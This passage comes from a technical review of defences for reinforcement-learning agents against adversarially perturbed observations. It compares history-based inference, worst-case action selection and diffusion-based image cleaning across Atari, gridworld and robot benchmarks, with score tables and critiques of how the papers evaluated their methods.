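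A small game could supply the proof, because the worst attack on an LSTM can be computed exactly there. The Freeway problem that Kaplowitz and colleagues solved has only 5,242 distinct situations from the agent's point of view, after merging equivalent states. Someone could train an LSTM on it, look up the network's action in each situation, and compute the worst attack. The best possible policies for this problem differ by about 0.06 depending on whether both sides have memory, so an LSTM has something to gain. Running a learned attack on the same network would then show how much less damage such attacks do than the worst one when the agent has memory.

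## Learned memory or explicit inference of the true state

Zhang and colleagues trained their LSTM policies end to end, so only the agent's reward shaped what the network stored. Other researchers built agents that first estimate the true state from past observations and actions, and then choose an action for the estimated state. This gives the memory a direct training signal, because a simulator can supply the true state at every step.

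### Replacing a suspicious observation

An early defence of this kind came from Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*. They left an ordinary Atari agent as it was and added a second network that predicts the next frame. One step runs as follows:

1. The predictor takes the last m frames and actions and computes the frame that the agent should see now.
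2. The program runs the policy on the predicted frame and on the frame that actually arrived, which gives two sets of action probabilities.
3. If the two sets differ by more than a fixed threshold, the program raises an alarm.
4. After an alarm the agent acts on the predicted frame, and otherwise on the real one.

The comparison concerns actions and not pixels, so small errors in the predicted picture do no harm unless they change the agent's choice.

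The predictor learned from a million frames of each game, none of them altered by an attack. Lin and colleagues tested the defence on five games against attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. The defence detected attacks better than three methods that examine one image at a time, and agents kept much of their score even when the attacker altered a large share of the frames. On Pong, detection was better when the predictor was more accurate.

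Russo and Proutiere objected to next-state prediction as a defence, arguing that false observations leave the agent with partial information, so the problem is no longer Markov and a robust policy needs some kind of memory. This objection applies only partly to Lin and colleagues' defence, because its predictor uses past frames and actions. But the predictor condenses that history into a single frame, and the policy acts on that frame as if it were correct. If the history fits two states that call for different actions, the policy receives no information about the uncertainty.

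The history may also be false. Lin and colleagues expected this to matter little because the attacker designs false frames to fool the policy, not the predictor. But that assumes the attacker doesn't know about the defence, and they tested only attackers of this kind. In the earlier corridor example, if an attacker shifts every report by one cell, each report matches what a predictor would predict from the previous ones, so the alarm never goes off.

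### Choosing the action with the best worst case

Sun and Zheng avoid betting on a single guess. Their agent keeps the set M of states that fit its past observations and actions. It looks up the lowest value that each action could have in M, and takes the action whose lowest value is highest:

maxₐ [ min over m in M of Q(m, a) ].

Suppose an agent in a corridor with a pit reads "5", and the attacker can shift the report by one cell. The agent has learned these action values:

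| Action | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Worst of 4, 5 and 6 | Worst of 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | −50 | 90 | 80 | −50 | 80 |
| Walk | 60 | 70 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

An agent that trusts the report will jump, and it loses 50 if it is actually in cell 4. A pessimistic agent without memory must treat all three cells as possible, so it walks and is guaranteed 40. A pessimistic agent with memory can jump and is guaranteed 80 if its earlier reports and moves rule out cell 4.

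The rule ignores how likely each candidate is. If the agent had a 1% chance of being in cell 4 and equal chances of the other two, jumping would be worth about 84 on average and walking about 55, yet it would still walk. This caution makes some sense, because the agent doesn't know the attacker's rule and so can't know the probabilities. The rule also never randomises, so in the three-state problem the agent would take the same action at every step and secure less from state 1 than it would by flipping a coin.

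Sun and Zheng use the same rule in training. The agent acts on reports from a simulated attacker, and its target for the value of an action is the reward plus γ times the best worst-case value at the next step. Agents with a smoothness penalty usually act on true states in training and see false ones only later. Sun and Zheng attribute some of these agents' failures to this mismatch.

They also prove a bound on how much return the agent loses compared with the best policy without attacks. The bound is proportional to ε, but at γ = 0.99 it multiplies an already large quantity by about 19,900, so it is as loose as the bounds for smooth policies. The proof covers the version without history.

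### A test where history clearly mattered

In large problems, Sun and Zheng replace the exact set M with the output of a particle filter network, which maintains a collection of weighted guesses about the state. Their version contains an LSTM, but one that they train to predict the true state and not to earn reward. They call the full method BP-DQN. At each step:

1. The network turns the past reports and actions into 30 guesses about the current state.
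2. The agent discards guesses that are more than ε away from the new report.
3. It applies the worst-case rule to the guesses that remain.

Unlike the exact set, the guesses may all miss the true state, so the method has no firm guarantee.

Sun and Zheng tested it on a 10 × 10 map with walls, where the agent observes its own two coordinates. The agent moves 0.5 per step and loses 1 point each time. It gains 200 points for reaching gold and loses 50 for hitting a bomb. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. The table gives the average score over ten episodes when the attacker could shift each observed coordinate by up to 0.5, the length of one step. PGD searches for the false observation that leads to the action with the lowest value, MinBest makes the best action less likely, and PA-AD is a learned attack.

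| Agent | No attack | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no defence | 157 | −53 | 98 | −36 |
| SA-DQN (smoothness penalty) | 21 | −100 | −100 | −68 |
| WocaR-DQN | −63 | −63 | −63 | −63 |
| Radial-DQN (adversarial loss) | −100 | −96 | −100 | −100 |
| BP-DQN | 163 | 176 | 114 | 177 |

BP-DQN's lead over the defended agents means little, because those agents had barely learned the task. An agent scores −100 if it wanders until time runs out, and Radial-DQN got that score even without an attack. The undefended DQN agent is a more useful comparison. None of the baselines was recurrent, so the experiment doesn't test whether an LSTM policy trained end to end would have done as well.

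Sun and Zheng's ablation is more informative about memory. Under the PGD attack, their BP-DQN agent's score fell from 176 to −71 when it applied its worst-case rule to random states near the reported one, without using any history. An ordinary DQN agent that acted on a single state estimated from history scored 46, about 100 points more than without the estimate. So in this task history helped even without pessimism, though far less than the two together, and pessimism alone was useless. The BP-DQN agent's drop may overstate the value of history, because the agent had trained with history and never learned to act without it.

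The attackers in these tests did not take the agent's memory into account. Sun and Zheng describe attacks that exploit or manipulate the agent's belief as an open problem.

### Cleaning a single image

For Atari games, Sun and Zheng's second method uses no history. It relies on pixel attacks almost always producing images that the game could never show. For example, Pong has a white bar whose brightness is always 236 out of 255. An attacker who shifts each pixel by up to 15 leaves the bar speckled with values between 221 and 251.

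A diffusion model can remove such speckles. In training, a program adds random noise to clean images in many small steps, and a network learns to estimate that noise so the program can remove it. Image generators start from pure noise and run the whole process in reverse. Sun and Zheng's method, DP-DQN, starts from the image the agent received, sometimes with a little extra noise, and runs only the last few steps of the reverse process. This pulls the image back towards pictures the game can produce. DP-DQN generates four cleaned versions and applies the worst-case rule to them. The table compares it with the same baselines under PA-AD at a limit of 15/255.

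| Agent | Pong, no attack | Pong, attacked | Freeway, no attack | Freeway, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no defence | 21 | −21 | 34 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | 21 | −20 | 30 | 0 |
| WocaR-DQN | 21 | −21 | 31.2 | 21.6 |
| Radial-DQN | 21 | −19 | 33.4 | 21.6 |
| DP-DQN, full diffusion model | 19.9 | 19.3 | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| DP-DQN, faster model | 20.8 | 18.2 | 31.2 | 28.9 |

Sun and Zheng attribute WocaR-DQN's score of 21.6 in Freeway to a policy that always moves forward, whatever is on the screen, so the score probably doesn't reflect partial robustness. Smooth networks did better at small limits. At 1/255, Radial-DQN kept its full score in both games and beat DP-DQN in Freeway.

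In Pong, cleaning the image produced nearly all of the improvement. An ordinary DQN agent that acted on one cleaned image scored 18.8, against 19.3 for the full method. An agent can therefore become much more robust without memory when the attack does not move the ball or the bats in the image.

Cleaning would probably fail on the map with gold and a bomb, because a false pair of coordinates looks like any other pair. The agent needs its history to notice that it can't be in that place. Sun and Zheng therefore use history for coordinates and cleaning for images. They think an agent needs both only against a stronger attacker, such as one who changes what an Atari image means as well as its pixels.

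They also describe DP-DQN as independent of the attacker's limit, because agents trained at 1/255 withstood attacks at 15/255. This is true of the trained policy but not quite of the whole defence, because the full diffusion model ran for 10 steps at the smaller limits and 30 at the largest. They also chose separate settings for the faster model for individual attacks and limits.

### Predictors that use the recent trajectory

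Yang and Xu (2024), in *DMBP*, combined diffusion with history for the simulated robots. Their setting is offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded runs and so can't practise against an attacker. Their diffusion model-based predictor works between the sensors and the policy:

1. It takes the new observation, the agent's last action and the last four states that it has already cleaned.
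2. A network estimates the error in the observation, given that history, and removes it over several diffusion steps.
3. The predictor does this 50 times in parallel and averages the results.
4. The agent acts on the average, which also joins the list of cleaned states.

Because each cleaned state helps clean the next one, mistakes can build up. A standard diffusion model learns from true past states, but in use it gets its own estimates. Yang and Xu therefore train on short stretches of up to six steps, in which the network's own estimates gradually replace the true states. When they trained on single steps instead, errors accumulated badly on Hopper.

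They attached the same predictor to five kinds of agent without retraining the agents. The table shows scores for two of them, where 0 is a random policy and about 100 is an expert. CQL has no special defence against false observations, while RORL is trained for smoothness. The attack searches for the observation that changes the agent's action most.

| Task and limit | CQL: no attack | CQL: attacked | CQL with predictor: attacked | RORL: no attack | RORL: attacked | RORL with predictor: attacked |
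|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 0.10 | 47.0 | 29.0 | 46.5 | 66.7 | 22.5 | 62.3 |
| Hopper, 0.10 | 96.9 | 32.1 | 88.9 | 103.1 | 51.6 | 97.5 |
| Walker2d, 0.15 | 79.9 | 19.7 | 78.4 | 88.7 | 81.9 | 90.5 |

For agents trained on data of mixed quality, the predictor restored most of the lost score. It helped the smooth agent too, so history was still useful when the agent was already smooth. Results were less consistent with expert data, and under one attack on Hopper the predictor lowered RORL's score from 79.8 to 59.4.

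However, the attack was weak. It tried 20 random errors and kept the worst of them, which is unlikely to be close to the worst permitted error in a space of 11 or 17 dimensions. Yang and Xu let the attacker choose errors according to the cleaned states, so the attack took the defence into account, but the attacker never planned beyond the current step.

Yang and Xu also assume that the agent knows its first state exactly. This is a large advantage because a true starting point can reveal a constant shift in position. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports that the predictor does poorly without true initial states, and that users have to set the number of diffusion steps by hand for each size and type of noise. The paper's method forecasts the constant part of the error, subtracts it, and uses the predictor to correct the rest.

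Other successors relax different assumptions. *ADG* (2025) criticises the predictor for needing clean training data and uses diffusion to repair corrupted datasets. *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (2025) deals with agents whose sensors miss part of the state even without an attack. It treats the perturbation as part of the noise that the diffusion model removes, and bounds the resulting error in the agent's value estimates.

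### When the false images make sense

A year later, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) built the stronger attacker that Sun and Zheng had imagined. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, they argue that earlier defences looked good because earlier attacks hardly changed what an image meant. Their own attack is not limited to small changes in each pixel, and it shows the agent realistic images with a different meaning, such as a street without the pedestrian who is really there.

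They tested DP-DQN and Yang and Xu's predictor, and gave both defences the last four steps of history. In one version of the attack, the false images also fit the false images before them. The average scores under this version were:

| Agent | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, no defence | −21.0 | 12.2 |
| DP-DQN | −21.0 | 10.6 |
| DQN with Yang and Xu's predictor | −20.6 | 19.2 |

Only the predictor in Freeway made a noticeable difference. This result shows that the objection from the theory of forged histories also applies to trained networks. If every image is plausible by itself and follows from the last one, there is no flaw for cleaning to remove or for a consistency check to detect.

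History helped more when the attacker built each false image on the true past. Both defences then scored about 22 in Freeway, compared with 1.2 for the undefended agent, but they still lost heavily in Pong. Sun and colleagues point out that even one true observation can expose a self-consistent false history if it comes before the damage is done. They did not test a recurrent policy trained end to end, which might have failed in the same way.

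### How the two approaches compare

There is no direct comparison between learned memory and explicit inference. Sun and Zheng did not test an LSTM policy, and neither did Yang and Xu. The robot results can't be compared directly across papers either, even for the same robot and nominal limit, because Zhang and colleagues rescaled the observations before applying the limit and Yang and Xu did not.

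Explicit inference needs a model of how the world responds to actions. The exact candidate set requires a list of possible transitions, and the trained versions need clean data to learn them from. Sun and Zheng needed only 30 episodes for their particle filter network, but the world has to be regular enough to predict. An LSTM policy needs no separate model, but it has to learn the useful parts of the dynamics from reward alone. If neither side has to learn, Kaplowitz and colleagues can compute the best use of history directly, but only for small problems with a complete model.

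An LSTM policy takes a lot of computation to train but little to run, while the diffusion methods are slow to run. In Pong, DP-DQN with the full diffusion model processed 6.6 frames per second, compared with 502 for SA-DQN. Atari agents usually choose an action 15 times a second, so the full model was too slow to play in real time. The faster diffusion model processed 93 frames per second, and BP-DQN, which has no diffusion model, processed 192 on its map. Training DP-DQN in Pong took about 50 hours, similar to WocaR-DQN. Sun and Zheng consider alternating training with a learned attacker impractical for games of this size because it needs too much computation.

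A recurrent policy trained with ATLA depends heavily on the attacker it trained against. A diffusion model learns from clean data and random noise, so it doesn't specialise in one attack, which is an advantage against small pixel changes. Other parts of these defences can still depend on the attack. BP-DQN's state estimator was trained on random attacks, and its values were learned under PGD attacks. Sun and Zheng also trained agents in an environment that was under attack, with only 30 clean episodes for the estimator. They describe the loss in performance as small, but on the map BP-DQN's score under PA-AD at the larger limit fell from 177 to 13.

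No explicit method has been tested with a search for attacks as thorough as the one Zhang and colleagues ran against their LSTM agents, so the explicit methods' high scores under attack are weaker evidence of robustness.

Both approaches reduce performance only slightly when there is no attack. BP-DQN scored about as well as ordinary DQN on the map, and DP-DQN lost at most about one point in Pong and three to five in Freeway. ATLA did not noticeably lower the normal reward of LSTM agents on any of the four robots. Lin and colleagues' design risks the smallest loss, because the agent acts on the real observation unless the alarm goes off, so only false alarms can lower its performance.
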